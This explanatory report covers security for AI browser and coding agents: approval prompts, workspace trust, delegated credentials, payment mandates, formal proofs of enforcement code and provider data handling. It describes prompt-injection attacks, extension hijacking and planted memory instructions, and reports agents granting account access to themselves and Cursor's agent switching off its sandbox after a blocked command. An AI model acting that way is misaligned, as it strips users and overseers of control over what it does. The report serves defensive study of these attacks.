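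If the agent's model writes the approval prompt, a hijacked model can describe a theft as routine. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work by Google DeepMind that anticipates such attacks, which use a harmless-looking summary to exploit a reviewer's trust in automation. Ordinary code should therefore copy the payee and amount from the form into the prompt. The prompt's wording can also push people towards approving. For an experiment on permissions, *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) used prompts that describe the action without recommending approval.

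The agent must also be unable to answer approval prompts itself. In a discussion at the web standards body W3C, recorded in *Agentic Browsing and the Web's Security Model* (2025), a participant pointed out that when a site asks for confirmation, an agent can just click "yes". The security company SquareX had already demonstrated something similar with Comet, according to IT Brew's *AI browsers are here, and so are attackers* (2025). While the agent was researching a project, a file-sharing app asked for access to the user's Google account and email, and the agent granted it. Requiring the user's fingerprint or passkey for approval would avoid this problem.

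### Whether people read the prompts

People respond less to a warning each time they see it, an effect psychologists call habituation. In a 2015 brain-imaging study, Anderson and colleagues found that activity in the brain's visual areas dropped sharply on the second viewing of a security warning. In a 2012 study of Android's permission screens by Felt and colleagues, only 17% of participants paid attention to the permissions when installing an app, and 3% of those surveyed online correctly answered all three questions about what the permissions meant.

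People do heed some warnings, though. Akhawe and Felt analysed more than 25 million browser warnings in 2013 and found that Chrome users clicked through about 70% of warnings for faulty encryption, but only about a quarter of those for malware and phishing. A warning seems to work better when it is rare and usually right.

Agents ask for permission often, and most of their requests are harmless. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of Claude Code approve 93% of its permission prompts. A careful reviewer might approve as many, so this figure alone doesn't show that people click without reading. But according to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. That is a problem for any system that learns a user's preferences from past approvals, because some of those approvals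 may not reflect what the user prefers.

Many users turn off approval prompts. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. In 80 of those, the agent had blanket approval in advance, often because the user would otherwise have faced hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompts gave the user too little information. Because people file reports when something goes wrong, these counts don't measure how often prompts prevented harm.

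Users who turn off approval prompts can still oversee their agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users auto-approve more often but also interrupt their agents more often. Interrupting works well in long coding sessions, where a developer can usually undo a bad edit, but it is less useful when a payment goes through in seconds.

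*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that asking for approval more often can make an agent less safe. It compares a guard that asks a handful of times with one that asks hundreds of times, whose user has stopped reading by the time the dangerous request arrives. The chance of stopping an attack is roughly the chance that the guard asks about it multiplied by the chance that the user notices it. In a hypothetical example, a selective guard asks about 80% of attacks and its rested user notices 90% of those, so it stops 72%. A guard that asks about everything stops only 30% if its tired user notices 30%. The argument fails if the selective guard is bad at picking what to ask about.

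Products offer little between the two extremes. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), which compares research proposals with five commercial agents, found that the only alternative to constant prompts is often a language model that reviews actions, and users may have little or no control over that model. One participant in the W3C discussion suggested asking at the start of a task instead. For example, the user would grant access to Gmail for that task, and the agent would be logged out of everything else. The user would then decide while already thinking about the task, but this approach can't cover a request that only makes sense later, such as the payment to the plumber.

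Even a careful refusal may not ensure that an agent stays within the user's limits. One person interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, after which the agent continued another way. They couldn't tell whether it still respected the limit they had tried to set.

### The dispute over workspace trust

When a developer opens a project folder, coding assistants commonly show a workspace trust prompt that asks whether to trust the folder. In October 2026, security researchers and vendors began a dispute over this prompt.

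Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* reports that Forever Security found ways out of the browsers built into five coding tools. In Codex, VS Code and Claude Desktop, opening one HTML file from a malicious project could expose the rest of the disk. The developer asks the assistant to set up the project and clicks a link the assistant offers. VS Code and Claude Desktop confined the page to the project's folder, but not a background script the page could start, and Codex had no such restriction. On Forever's test machine, the script collected login keys and other secrets and sent them out.

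Anthropic and Microsoft declined Forever's reports, saying that the developer had agreed to trust the folder. Gal Weizman, who wrote up the research, replied that these tools are unusable on an untrusted project, "so everyone just hits 'Trust'", and that the trust prompt doesn't protect users. As of 29 October, Codex and VS Code still had no fix, and OpenAI had not answered Forever's report.

The vendors have a reasonable case that users must take responsibility at some point, since anyone who runs a stranger's program gives it access to their computer anyway. But users can accept only the risks the prompt describes. Claude Code's prompt reads "Quick safety check: Is this a project you created or one you trust?" According to Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* (2026), an earlier version warned that the project could run code and let the developer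 trust the folder with that feature disabled, an option Anthropic later removed. In Claude Code and three rival tools, the default answer is "yes", so pressing Enter can start the project's own programs before the model has done anything.

An approval can also remain in force after the content the user approved has changed. Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* reports that in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, trusting a folder covers every later change to its files, whoever makes it. Mindgard reported this to the three vendors in February 2026, and all of them closed the reports. Mindgard sells security products, so it benefits when people worry about such risks, but the vendors mostly dispute who is responsible for the behaviour, not whether it occurs.

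Weizman is probably right about how people use the prompt, and a vendor that knows this shouldn't rely on the prompt as the only boundary. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* recommends a new approval each time an action would break the agent's isolation. Frequent prompts would tire users, so NVIDIA first has software block most of the dangerous actions, including connections to arbitrary websites. Reusing an old approval would also be a mistake in a browser, where one "always allow" for a site would cover anything strangers post there afterwards.

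Forever's attack on Cursor tested an approval for a single action. A web page showed a harmless-looking button that concealed a command for the agent. The agent asked to run the command, and one keypress approved it. When Cursor's sandbox blocked the command, the agent turned the sandbox off and tried again, although nothing on the page told it to. The attack didn't work every time, and Cursor fixed the flaw on 1 October.

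### The session cookie as delegation

Users also delegate authority without seeing any prompt whenever an agent uses their session cookie. The cookie identifies the account, but not who is controlling the browser or for what task.

The security company Token has an agent, Rehearsal, that answers questions about its platform by opening pages, applying filters and filling in forms in the user's session. According to Playtech.ro's *Un agent AI creat pentru securitate a încălcat toate regulile de protecție*, Token found that Rehearsal broke three of the company's own principles because it had the user's identity, it had the user's access, and the server couldn't distinguish its actions from the user's.

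Token controlled both the Rehearsal agent and the platform, so it could change both. The platform now dims and locks the screen while Rehearsal is working, and logs everything the agent attempts, including blocked actions. Rehearsal can view dashboards but not change them. It needs the user's approval to save anything, and it doesn't fill in fields that hold secrets. A company whose employees use a third-party agent on its website has none of these connections between the agent and the site.

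An account login can extend this authority to other computers. Claude Dispatch let people send tasks from a phone or browser to Claude Desktop, which runs commands on a computer. In November 2026, Weizman's *ThisBash Escape* reported that a browser extension able to control the Claude website could use Dispatch to run code on any machine signed in to the same account. A malicious extension on someone's home computer could therefore reach their work laptop. Anthropic is retiring Dispatch, but Weizman says other Claude features share the design.

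### Narrow credentials and agents that identify themselves

NIST, the US standards agency, wants agents to have their own identifiers and credentials, tied to the user they work for. An existing standard called OAuth token exchange can do this. Ping Identity's *Identity for AI* contrasts it with impersonation, in which software holds a token that lets it do anything the user can. With token exchange, the agent trades the user's token for a new one that names both of them. For the GitLab task of commenting on one issue, a simplified token might contain:

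```
user:     ana
actor:    browser-agent
audience: gitlab.example
scope:    comment on issue 745
expires:  in 10 minutes
```

GitLab's server would reject a request to delete a project even if the agent had been compromised. Its log would record that the agent, not Ana, wrote the comment, which an outside auditor could check. Short-lived credentials help against malicious instructions planted in an agent's memory to take effect later. Unmitigated Risk's *From Persistent to Ephemeral* describes one that stayed dormant for days until the user said "thank you", and recommends new credentials for every task.

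Permissions this narrow work only if the site offers them and its ordinary pages accept them. Most websites expect a cookie, so an agent that clicks through pages usually gets full access. Password managers solve the smaller problem of keeping the password from the agent. IT Brew reports that in a system 1Password built with the browser company Browserbase, the agent requests access to a site, a person approves it, and the agent never receives the password. Once logged in, however, the agent has the same kind of session as any other user.

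Web Bot Auth, a draft standard at the Internet Engineering Task Force, lets an agent identify itself to a website. The company that runs the agent publishes a public key at a known web address and signs each request with the matching private key, which it keeps secret. The website uses the public key to check who signed the request. This works well for a cloud browser, where the company controls the machine that sends the request. An agent on the user's own computer would need a signing key stored there, where other software might steal it.

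A valid signature establishes which company's agent is visiting, but as Playtech.ro notes, the site still needs to know whom the agent is acting for and what that person has allowed. Companies also have reasons not to identify their agents. One participant in the W3C discussion, for example, asked why a site wouldn't charge agents a different price. Leaving agents unidentified has already led to litigation.

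### A payment mandate, step by step

Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, covers both the user's identity and the task. It relies on mandates, which are digitally signed records of what the user has authorised. Anyone who alters a signed record invalidates its signature. In the original design, a purchase of earbuds would go roughly like this:

1. The agent turns the user's request into an intent mandate. This describes the purchase in ordinary language, sets conditions such as a limit of £80, and has an expiry time. The user signs it with a key on their own device.
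2. The agent chooses a product and sends the shop its request with the mandate.
3. The shop prepares a basket with the exact product and price, and signs it to commit itself to those terms.
4. If the user is present, they review the basket and sign it as well, which creates a cart mandate. If they are away, the intent mandate takes the place of this approval, though the shop can insist that the user come back and confirm.
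5. The card network and the bank receive a payment mandate, which tells them that an agent was involved and whether the user was present.

Before accepting the order, the shop can check that the user's signature is valid, the mandate hasn't expired and the price is within the limit. These checks are deterministic, and a bank or auditor can repeat them later from the same records.

Mandates with a spending limit would have helped against Zenity's attack on Atlas. SC Media's *Agentic anarchy* reports that the attack went through Amazon's shopping assistant and swapped a cheap order for an Xbox. The Xbox would have cost more than the mandate allowed. However, the shop would have to check the mandate again whenever an order changed.

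A manipulated agent could still misstate the request in the first step, for example by leaving out the shop the user named, and the user might sign without reading it. It could buy any earbuds under £80. It could also skip the protocol and use the card saved in the shop's ordinary checkout, so the mandate protects the user only if the agent has no other way to pay.

### Valid authority and the wrong earbuds

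Suppose the user signs a mandate to buy the best-reviewed earbuds under £80 and goes out. The Aurora Buds cost £79 and average 4.30 stars over 20 reviews. A rival pair costs £65 and averages 4.32 over 25 reviews. Someone then posts a false five-star review of the Aurora Buds, which raises their average to 4.33. The agent buys them, although it has followed no planted instruction and has compared the averages correctly.

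| What the shop relies on | An £400 console instead | The wrong earbuds |
|---|---|---|
| Session cookie | Allowed | Allowed |
| Web Bot Auth signature | Allowed | Allowed |
| Token for one order under £80 | Blocked | Allowed |
| Intent mandate, user away | Blocked | Allowed |
| Cart mandate, user present | Blocked if the user reads the basket | Allowed unless the user doubts the reviews |

Code can check that a £79 price is within an £80 limit, but the mandate gives it no way to determine which earbuds have the best honest reviews. The shop could investigate, but it has little reason to turn down a sale.

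A participant in the W3C discussion raised almost this case, asking what would stop a site from steering an agent to a slightly more expensive product within its price limit. He said this becomes a business opportunity because so many people use the same agent. Another participant found this much less frightening than a shop, or a stranger commenting on its site, being able to read the user's email. That seems right for earbuds, since the mandate caps the loss at £80, but a price limit offers much less reassurance when the agent is choosing a doctor or an investment.

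A more informative basket could show that the two pairs' ratings differed by 0.01 stars and that a review posted that morning had determined the choice. SPIDES would at least stop and ask the user, but the user would then have to judge the reviews, which they had asked the agent to do.

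## Proofs about the software that enforces the rules

SPIDES's two policies, ceLLMate's permissions and an £80 mandate all depend on a program that checks every action against them. That program can be small enough for someone to prove that it never skips a check.

### Why a proof can cover the code but not the model

A language model computes its answers from billions of learned numbers, and nobody has defined "obeying a stranger" precisely enough to prove that those numbers never produce it. A proof about the enforcing code gets around this by assuming nothing about the model's answers. In simplified form, the code might be:

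```
request = model(context)
if allowed(request, labels):
    run(request)
else:
    stop()
```

The command `run` appears only once in the program, after the check, so the program runs a request only if `allowed` accepts it. This argument is trivial, but it would hold even if an attacker wrote all of the model's answers.

Costa and colleagues define a formal model of agents that supports this kind of argument. Ordinary code called a planner receives each new message and then queries the language model, calls a tool or finishes. They represent the language model as a function that takes the conversation and returns either text or a request for a tool call, and they assume nothing about which one it returns. Only the planner can make the call, so the check goes between the request and the call.

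Proving that `labels` is correct takes more work. The usual method is induction. At the start, the label covers everything in the agent's context. If it covers everything before a step, and the code combines it with the label of whatever that step adds, it still covers everything afterwards. The label is therefore correct after any number of steps, but the proof has to assume that each tool labels its results correctly.

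### Non-interference

Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer introduced the standard definition of a program that leaks nothing in 1982. They called it non-interference. If two runs differ only in their secret inputs, an outsider sees the same thing in both. Let p be the public inputs, s and s′ any two sets of secret inputs, and View everything the outsider can observe. Then:

View(p, s) = View(p, s′)

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the comparison also has to hold those random choices fixed.

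An outsider's view includes which pages the agent opens, so an implicit flow such as the visit to the clinic's booking page violates non-interference.

The integrity counterpart replaces secret inputs with untrusted ones. Let t be the trusted inputs, u and u′ any two versions of the untrusted content, and Acts the agent's consequential actions with their arguments:

Acts(t, u) = Acts(t, u′)

An agent with this property would make exactly the same payments whether or not the fake invoice was in the inbox.

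It also couldn't reliably buy the best-reviewed earbuds. Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if a single sequence of actions solves it whatever the data are. This task isn't data-independent, because the correct purchase is the Aurora Buds under some reviews and the rival pair under others. An agent that satisfies the equation has to use the same sequence for every possible set of reviews, so it must sometimes buy the wrong pair.

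Useful agents therefore need exceptions that let private data reach a new reader (declassification) or let untrusted data influence an action (endorsement). A designer can sometimes prove a limit on how much information an exception lets through. For example, if each of UCM's five questions about a hidden element has ten possible answers, there are at most 100,000 combinations of answers for that element. This limit doesn't measure harm, however, since one wrong "true" in the GitLab example was enough to let an attacker into the project.

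Non-interference is also hard to enforce because it is defined over pairs of runs, and a monitor observes only one run. A monitor is better suited to safety properties, which are rules that a run breaks at a definite moment, such as "never click on a site outside this list". It can block the offending action at that moment. To enforce non-interference, it would also have to block many harmless actions.

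This is why FIDES is designed to provide explicit secrecy. Roughly, this means that for a given sequence of agent actions, changing the secrets would not change the data those actions send out. The visit to the clinic's page would meet this requirement.

### How strong the existing claims are

FIDES has the most formal support of the four designs compared here. According to Costa and colleagues, the properties that label tracking with a monitor can enforce are a combination of explicit secrecy and safety, which they consider enough to stop most practical injection attacks. In their threat model, the descriptions of the agent's tools are trusted, so if a user installed a third-party tool whose description contained an injection, the agent would read that description under a trusted label.

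CaMeL runs a plan written before any model reads untrusted data. The 2025 paper on CaMeL defines security as a game that the attacker wins by getting the agent to make a tool call outside the set that the user's request allows. The paper claims "provable security" for the tasks CaMeL completes, but it argues this from the interpreter's design and does not give a machine-checked proof of the code. A strict mode also labels values computed inside a branch with the source of the branch's condition, which catches some implicit flows. CaMeL's developers acknowledge that information can still leak in other ways, such as through how long a program takes to run.

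Zverev and colleagues list four guarantees for SPIDES. Two, like its policies, cover the integrity of consequential actions and the confidentiality of private data. The third is that the agent's context contains no attacker-controlled or restricted content until the agent asks to reveal some. The fourth is that the quarantined model's output can go only to another quarantined call, to the agent with the output's label attached, or to the user.

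The argument covers sixteen Playwright tools, using the worst case whenever a tool's effect is uncertain. A full proof would have to cover the example of the false account number under a charity appeal. There, the induction would fail when the agent clicks "Pay" unless the label on the typed number also applied to the click.

Zverev and colleagues describe these guarantees as independent of the model's safety against attacks, but they assume that the model and its provider are trustworthy and that an attacker controls the model's output only when its input contains untrusted content. If someone at the provider secretly trained the model to empty bank accounts, it could do so in a trusted context, and the trusted-action policy would allow it.

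Villa and Tan call their argument for Prismata an "informal proof". They list three things an attacker could try: influencing the action gate, influencing the layer-by-layer labels, or getting past enforcement. The reasoning about the gate resembles integrity non-interference, because a review that an attacker plants outside an element's path doesn't change the gate's input.

But a permission can still be wrong even if no attacker influenced it. The gate might wrongly classify the password form as necessary for buying earbuds, even on a page with no injection. For cases where a stranger's text is on the path with no earlier clue, Villa and Tan can offer only a measurement of how rare they are.

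| Design | Support for the claim | Trusted computing base | One assumption that would void it if false |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIDES | Formal model and analysis | Planner, policy engine, tools that assign labels | Tool descriptions are honest |
| CaMeL | Formal definition, argument from the design | Interpreter, policies, tools that assign tags | The user's request contains no attacker's text |
| SPIDES | Stated guarantees, tool-by-tool argument | Browser, agent software, modified Playwright, model and provider, site operators, approving user | No attacker's script runs in a trusted page |
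| Prismata | Informal proof and a survey of websites | Enforcement code, browser automation software, labeling models | The agent can't run its own code in a page |

The assumption listed for SPIDES matters because SPIDES's labels are part of the page. A script that got into the shop's page through cross-site scripting, an old kind of website flaw, could relabel a review as trusted.

These arguments are all about designs, and the code may not match them. SPIDES's modified Playwright is supposed to give every byte of a page outline exactly one label. An error in that code could expose a review even if the policies were perfect. Zverev and colleagues used Claude to write some of their code and reviewed it themselves, which is careful practice but doesn't prove the code correct.

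### Checking the rules by automated reasoning

Amazon's policy language, Cedar, has stronger evidence behind its code. Its developers wrote a mathematical model of the language in Lean, a system in which a computer checks each step of a proof. They have proved, for example, that a `forbid` rule always overrides a `permit` rule. Customers run a separate program written in Rust. The developers check that program against the model by sending huge numbers of random requests to both and comparing the answers, which does not prove that the two always agree.

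Automated reasoning can also answer questions about a particular policy. Suppose a bank has two rules, slightly simplified:

```
permit (action == Transfer) when { approved };
permit (action == Transfer) when { knownPayee && amount < 100 };
```

A reviewer wants to know whether any rule can permit a transfer without approval. Software turns the question into a formula, in which ∧ means "and", ∨ means "or" and ¬ means "not":

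¬approved ∧ (approved ∨ (knownPayee ∧ amount < 100))

A program called a solver then searches for values that make the formula true. It might return a transfer of £50 to a known payee. The bank may have intended this exception or overlooked it. If the bank adds `forbid (action == Transfer) unless { approved }`, the formula gains the condition "∧ approved". A transfer can't be both approved and not approved, so the solver reports that no such transfer exists. This result covers every payee and every amount, including those no tester would have tried.

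If there are only two rules, anyone can see the answer by reading them, but not when an employer, a browser maker and a website have each written hundreds. Cedar leaves out loops and other features that would make such questions much harder to answer.

The analysis takes the value of `approved` as given. If the agent can set it by clicking "yes" in a dialog, the solver's answer is still correct, but the rule doesn't protect the user. A browser agent clicks buttons instead of calling `Transfer`, so something like ceLLMate's sitemap has to identify the transfer before the rule can apply.

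### The verified browser kernel

Researchers have proved security properties for the kernel of a working browser called Quark, presented in *Establishing Browser Security Guarantees through Formal Shim Verification* (Jang, Tatlock and Lerner, 2012). The kernel is a small program that the rest of the browser must go through to use the network, the screen or stored cookies. Each tab runs WebKit, the engine behind Safari, inside a sandbox.

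Jang and colleagues wrote the kernel in Coq, another system for machine-checked proofs. They proved that one tab can't interfere with another, that one domain can't read or alter another's cookies, and that the address bar shows the right address. The proofs hold even if an attacker has completely taken over a tab. Only the kernel, which has under a thousand lines of code, had to be verified, and not the roughly one million lines of WebKit.

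The proofs for the Quark browser did not cover the operating system, the compiler or the sandbox that stops a tab from bypassing the kernel. Quark was a research prototype that lacked some standard browser features. Its guarantees apply between tabs, so they would not protect an agent from malicious instructions in a stranger's review on a shop's own page.

A browser agent could use the same structure, with the language model in WebKit's role as the large, untrusted component. The kernel's task would be harder, because it would have to determine what a click does as well as which site it goes to.

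### From a proof to a product

Pages can change while the agent is using them. Prismata captures the page again after every action, and the agent can't click an element that appears after the capture because it has no identifier. But a page's script could still change what an existing button does between the capture and the click. Villa and Tan say only that Prismata adds no new risk of this kind. SPIDES checks an action's target and leaves the site operator responsible for what the page's scripts and servers do next. Trusting the operator is reasonable for an honest shop, but a proof would have to include that trust as an assumption.

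A product may also give the model inputs that the proof doesn't cover. Willison's *Unseeable prompt injections in screenshots* discusses a Brave report on injections that a model can read in a screenshot but people can't see. If a vendor added screenshots to SPIDES as a fallback for confusing pages, a stranger's words could enter the agent's context without a label. The guarantee about that context would then be false, even though the code that enforces it was unchanged.

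Another large assumption is that the browser is secure. Zverev and colleagues exclude attacks that exploit the browser or the website, because other defences exist for them. Those defences sometimes fail, and an attacker who controls the browser can skip the agent's checks.

Malicious extensions can attack the agent without taking over the whole browser. In September 2026, Forever Security described BragJack, an attack on five products (The Hacker News, *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon*, 2026). In each product, a model on the company's servers controls a privileged component in the browser that can view the screen or take actions. The component accepts commands only from one trusted web page, such as `perplexity.ai` for Comet. An extension isn't supposed to be able to command the component, but it can change web pages. BragJack used two common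 permissions, one for editing pages and one for altering network traffic, to insert code into the trusted page and send commands as if they came from the vendor.

In Comet, Edge, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome, the extension could control the agent. In Chrome, the extension couldn't control the agent, but it could read local files and turn on the camera and microphone. Google fixed that flaw in early January, a few weeks before it launched auto browse.

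The consulting firm Ankura (2026) calls the technique "prompt forcing", because the attacker supplies the whole prompt and the model's guardrails never treat it as untrusted content. The designs above would have the same weakness. SPIDES labels the user's request as trusted, so a forged request would pass the trusted-action policy. The attacker's words would also be part of the trusted input t, so integrity non-interference would hold, as proved, even if the attacker spent the user's money.

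BragJack works only if the victim has installed the attacker's extension, and The Hacker News reports no attacks outside the researchers' demonstrations. The flaws in Chrome and Edge are listed in the public vulnerability database. The findings on the other three products rest on Forever's own account, although Ankura says that the vendors have patched the flaws. IANS's *Flaw in Claude’s Chrome Extension Allows Threat Actors to Hijack AI Agents* (2026) reported an earlier case in May, in which LayerX researchers found that any other extension, even one with no special permissions, could give instructions to Claude's extension.

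The trusted computing base therefore has to include the channel that carries the user's request. A vendor could reduce the damage from a forged request by showing approval prompts in the browser's own interface, because an extension that can only edit web pages shouldn't be able to alter or click them.

Updates are a more routine problem, because a proof covers only the version its authors examined. Google fixed its BragJack flaw in Chrome 143 in January, and by July Microsoft was fixing its own in Edge 150, seven versions later in the numbering the two browsers share. If a proof is machine-checked, a company can rerun the check on every new version and reject any change that breaks it, whereas an informal proof requires someone to reread the argument and the code. Replacing the agent's model doesn't have to affect a proof that assumes nothing about the model's answers, but Prismata's labeling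 models would need testing again.

### What outsiders can inspect in Chrome

Parker writes that Chrome's origin sets should provide protection that "can be audited and reasoned about within the client", meaning the browser on the user's computer. The claim about reasoning is plausible because the rule that the agent never clicks or types on a site outside the writable list is a safety property of ordinary code. Someone could in principle prove it, as Jang and colleagues did for Quark. Google's announcement includes no such proof, and a proof couldn't cover the critic model's choice of sites for the list.

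Outside researchers can audit some of this today. They can read the public Chromium code, build test pages like those from the University of Washington to see what the agent reads, and compare the agent's work log with the requests that leave the browser. Google pays up to $20,000 for a demonstrated breach of the agent's security boundaries.

These methods don't confirm that the critic receives only metadata. BragJack also showed that the Gemini panel received its commands from a page at `gemini.google.com`. Even a complete review of the client's code would not cover that page's code, which Google can change without updating the browser.

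Chrome could assume that an attacker may already control the page, as Quark assumed about its tabs, and enforce the origin lists against the page. But if a Google server decides which sites join the lists, an auditor would also need evidence about the server, such as attestation of the software it runs.

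## Data sent to the provider, and how its handling can be checked

Most browser agents run their model on a company's servers, so the agent has to send the company what it reads before it can decide what to click. Even an agent that resisted every planted instruction would send this data. The designs described so far mostly don't address this problem, and Zverev and colleagues assume that the provider of SPIDES's model is trustworthy. A user can read the provider's promises, and researchers can watch what leaves the device, but checking what happens to the data afterwards requires evidence from the servers.

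### What leaves the device and what providers keep

When an unprotected agent opens the earbuds page, the provider receives the page's outline or a screenshot, including the last four digits of the saved card. The model's context also includes earlier observations, so a request near the end of a task may contain text from every page the agent has read.

Some products collect more than the current page. Atlas, OpenAI's retired browser, could create "browser memories" from the pages a user visited. OpenAI deleted a page's raw content after summarising it and kept the summary for up to seven days, according to *ChatGPT Browser Assistants FAQs*, a digest of OpenAI's terms by the vendor Magic Mirror Security. In *Comet privacy*, a blogger reports turning off Comet's assistant and every privacy and security setting, then watching the browser's traffic. Comet still sent Perplexity the address of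 each page they opened. This is one person's test, but the behaviour matches what the class action against Perplexity alleges. An address alone can be revealing, for example if it names a medical condition.

OpenAI's Atlas browser had a setting that let the company train its models on the content a user browsed. *ChatGPT Atlas data controls and privacy* states that this setting was off by default. But according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Atlas*, users who had allowed training on their ChatGPT conversations had also allowed it for browser memories and pages they attached in the sidebar. These users could therefore contribute a page to training by asking a question about it, even with the browsing setting off.

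OpenAI's *Data controls in ChatGPT* explains that users can choose whether their conversations help train the company's models. Since an agent reads pages during a conversation, a cautious user should assume that this choice covers those pages too.

Anthropic has a similar setting for Claude's consumer accounts. Magic Mirror Security's *Claude Browser Assistant FAQs* reports that Anthropic may keep data for up to five years if the user allows training, and for about 30 days if not. The same page describes training as opt-in, but adds that new sessions may become eligible for training if users leave the setting unchanged after Anthropic asks about it.

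Data can also outlast the product that collected it. Deleting ChatGPT chats doesn't delete Atlas's browser memories, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT Atlas retirement* tells former users not to assume that uninstalling the browser deletes them either. Users can request deletion through OpenAI's privacy portal, but they can't confirm from their own computer that OpenAI has deleted anything.

### What researchers have measured

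Vekaria, Canino and colleagues (2025), in *Big Help or Big Brother?*, tested ten popular Chrome extensions that answer questions about web pages. They routed a laptop's traffic through a proxy, a program that relays messages between a computer and the internet, and set the browser to trust it so that they could read encrypted traffic. With each extension, they visited ten public sites, such as CNN, and ten private ones, including Gmail and a university health portal. On each site, they asked for a summary and then for a particular detail from the page, for a total of 200 runs.

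Nine of the ten extensions sent requests to their maker's own servers, which then queried a language model. Merlin collected what the user had typed into forms, including a social security number on the US tax agency's site. Harpa collected health records, students' grades and private messages, although its maker wrote "we do not collect or sell userdata" on its page in Chrome's extension store. Merlin also sent the user's questions to Google Analytics, and Harpa and MaxAI sent page addresses to Mixpanel, another analytics service.

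Two extensions were more careful. Wiseone asked for consent on each new site. Perplexity's extension sent only the page's address, and Perplexity's server fetched the page without the user's login, so it never retrieved anything private. A browser agent can't use this method for a task inside an account, because it has to read the private page.

The researchers also tested for profiling by giving each extension hints about an invented user, a rich Californian in his thirties or so who liked horses, and then asking yes-or-no questions about him. When the hints came through searches, four extensions answered yes on location, age, gender, wealth and interests. The evidence of profiling is weaker for two of them, because they had also answered yes on age and interests in control runs without hints.

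The study is now dated. Vekaria and colleagues published the final version, which covers nine extensions instead of ten, in August 2025. Most of the products were wrappers around other companies' models. The researchers triggered the summaries themselves and found no sign that the extensions recorded ordinary scrolling and clicking. The results are better evidence of what an extension can collect than of what Claude in Chrome or auto browse collects today.

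The closest later study is *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents* (2025), in which Ukani, Haddadi and colleagues made 15 measurements on each of eight agents. According to Help Net Security's *Browser agents don't always respect your privacy choices*, the eight included ChatGPT Agent, Comet and Claude for Chrome, and the researchers found 30 vulnerabilities, with at least one in every product. *SPILLage* (2026), summarising this work, notes that some agents weaken the browser's own defences, for example by disabling tracker blocking. Much of the study concerns what websites learn about the user, so it only partly updates the earlier findings about providers.

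A larger 2026 survey by Incogni, a company that sells data removal, found that 52% of 442 AI extensions for Chrome collect user data, IT-Online reports. Incogni examined the extensions' permissions and declared practices, according to Help Net Security's *Grammarly and QuillBot are among widely used Chrome extensions*. The true share could be higher, since Harpa's store page is a reason not to rely on declarations.

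Traffic measurements are a good way to catch a company that collects more data than it admits, but they can't show whether the company deletes the data after 30 days or trains a model on it.

### Private Cloud Compute, step by step

If an ordinary cloud service claims not to log user data, researchers generally can't check the claim, and an update could add logging without outsiders noticing. Encrypting messages on their way to the server doesn't prevent this, because the model needs readable text. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a system built to address these problems for the AI features on Apple's phones and computers.

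Apple's solution combines attestation with a public log. Each server's hardware takes a measurement of its software, which is a cryptographic checksum that changes if anyone alters the code. A request then goes roughly like this:

1. Apple enters the measurements of each software release in the public log. Nobody can later remove an entry without detection.
2. When a server starts, its hardware runs only code that Apple has signed and approved for that server.
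3. The user's device asks for available servers and receives a small selection. Each server supplies a certificate, a public encryption key and its signed measurements.
4. The device checks these and encrypts the request so that only servers with logged software can read it.
5. The server decrypts the request, runs the model, returns the answer and deletes the data.

The device's decision in the fourth step is ordinary code, which in simplified form might be:

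```
for server in offered_servers:
    if valid(server.certificate) and server.measurements in public_log:
        send(encrypt(request_key, server.public_key))
```

Apple also left out the tools that staff would normally use to inspect a running server, such as remote login and general-purpose logging. A relay run by another company hides the user's IP address, and the request carries a single-use credential that isn't tied to an identity. An attacker who had broken into one server would therefore struggle to route a particular person's requests to it.

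Researchers can download the server software for Apple's Private Cloud Compute, compare it with the log and run a simulated server on a Mac. Apple has published source code for some components, including those that create and check attestations, and pays rewards starting at $50,000 for serious flaws, according to AppleInsider's *Apple offers Private Cloud Compute up for a security probe*.

Apple promises to publish each release within 90 days of its log entry, or sooner if the relevant software updates are out. The device checks only that the software is in the log, so users may send data to a version no outsider has examined yet. If that version secretly copied their data, Apple would later have to publish the evidence or visibly break its promise. I think this strongly deters a company with a reputation to lose, but it doesn't protect people whose data leaks before the release is published.

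### What the audits of Google's and WhatsApp's systems found

Google's Private AI Compute does a similar job for Google's phones, but the phone relies on Borg Prime, the system that manages tasks across Google's network, to check the servers' attestations. Borg Prime issues a server a token after checking its attestation. The phone encrypts its request with a public key built into its software, and Google's key store decrypts the request only for a server that holds a token.

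The security firm NCC Group spent 100 person-days reviewing this system for Google. In the public summary, *Private AI Compute in the Cloud*, Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) conclude that the system protects users well against a rogue employee. However, Google "as a whole organization" could still expose the data, for example by having Borg Prime issue tokens to a modified server.

They consider some such power unavoidable, because whoever designs the chips that process readable data can build in a way to copy it. The same argument applies to Apple, which designs its own server chips. Computing on data that stays encrypted would remove the need to trust the chip designer, but the known methods are many orders of magnitude too slow for AI models.

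The flaws they found were fairly minor. The most relevant to privacy was a timing weakness in the relay that hides users' IP addresses. Under particular conditions, it could be used to identify someone. Google replied that traffic from many users makes this difficult in practice. The review did not cover the phone apps or the AMD-based platform that parts of the system run on. At the time, Google published checksums of its server software but was still only planning to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence.

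WhatsApp's Private Processing summarises messages that Meta is not supposed to be able to read. As with Apple's system, the user's device verifies the server's attestation. It compares the measurements with a record that a third party holds, according to Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025). Before the launch, Meta hired Trail of Bits to examine it. The reviewers found 28 issues, eight of them of high severity, as described in Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026). Several would have let a compromised server pass attestation:

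- The server loaded some settings after the hardware had taken its measurement. A malicious employee could have used one of these settings to load a program that copied every message.
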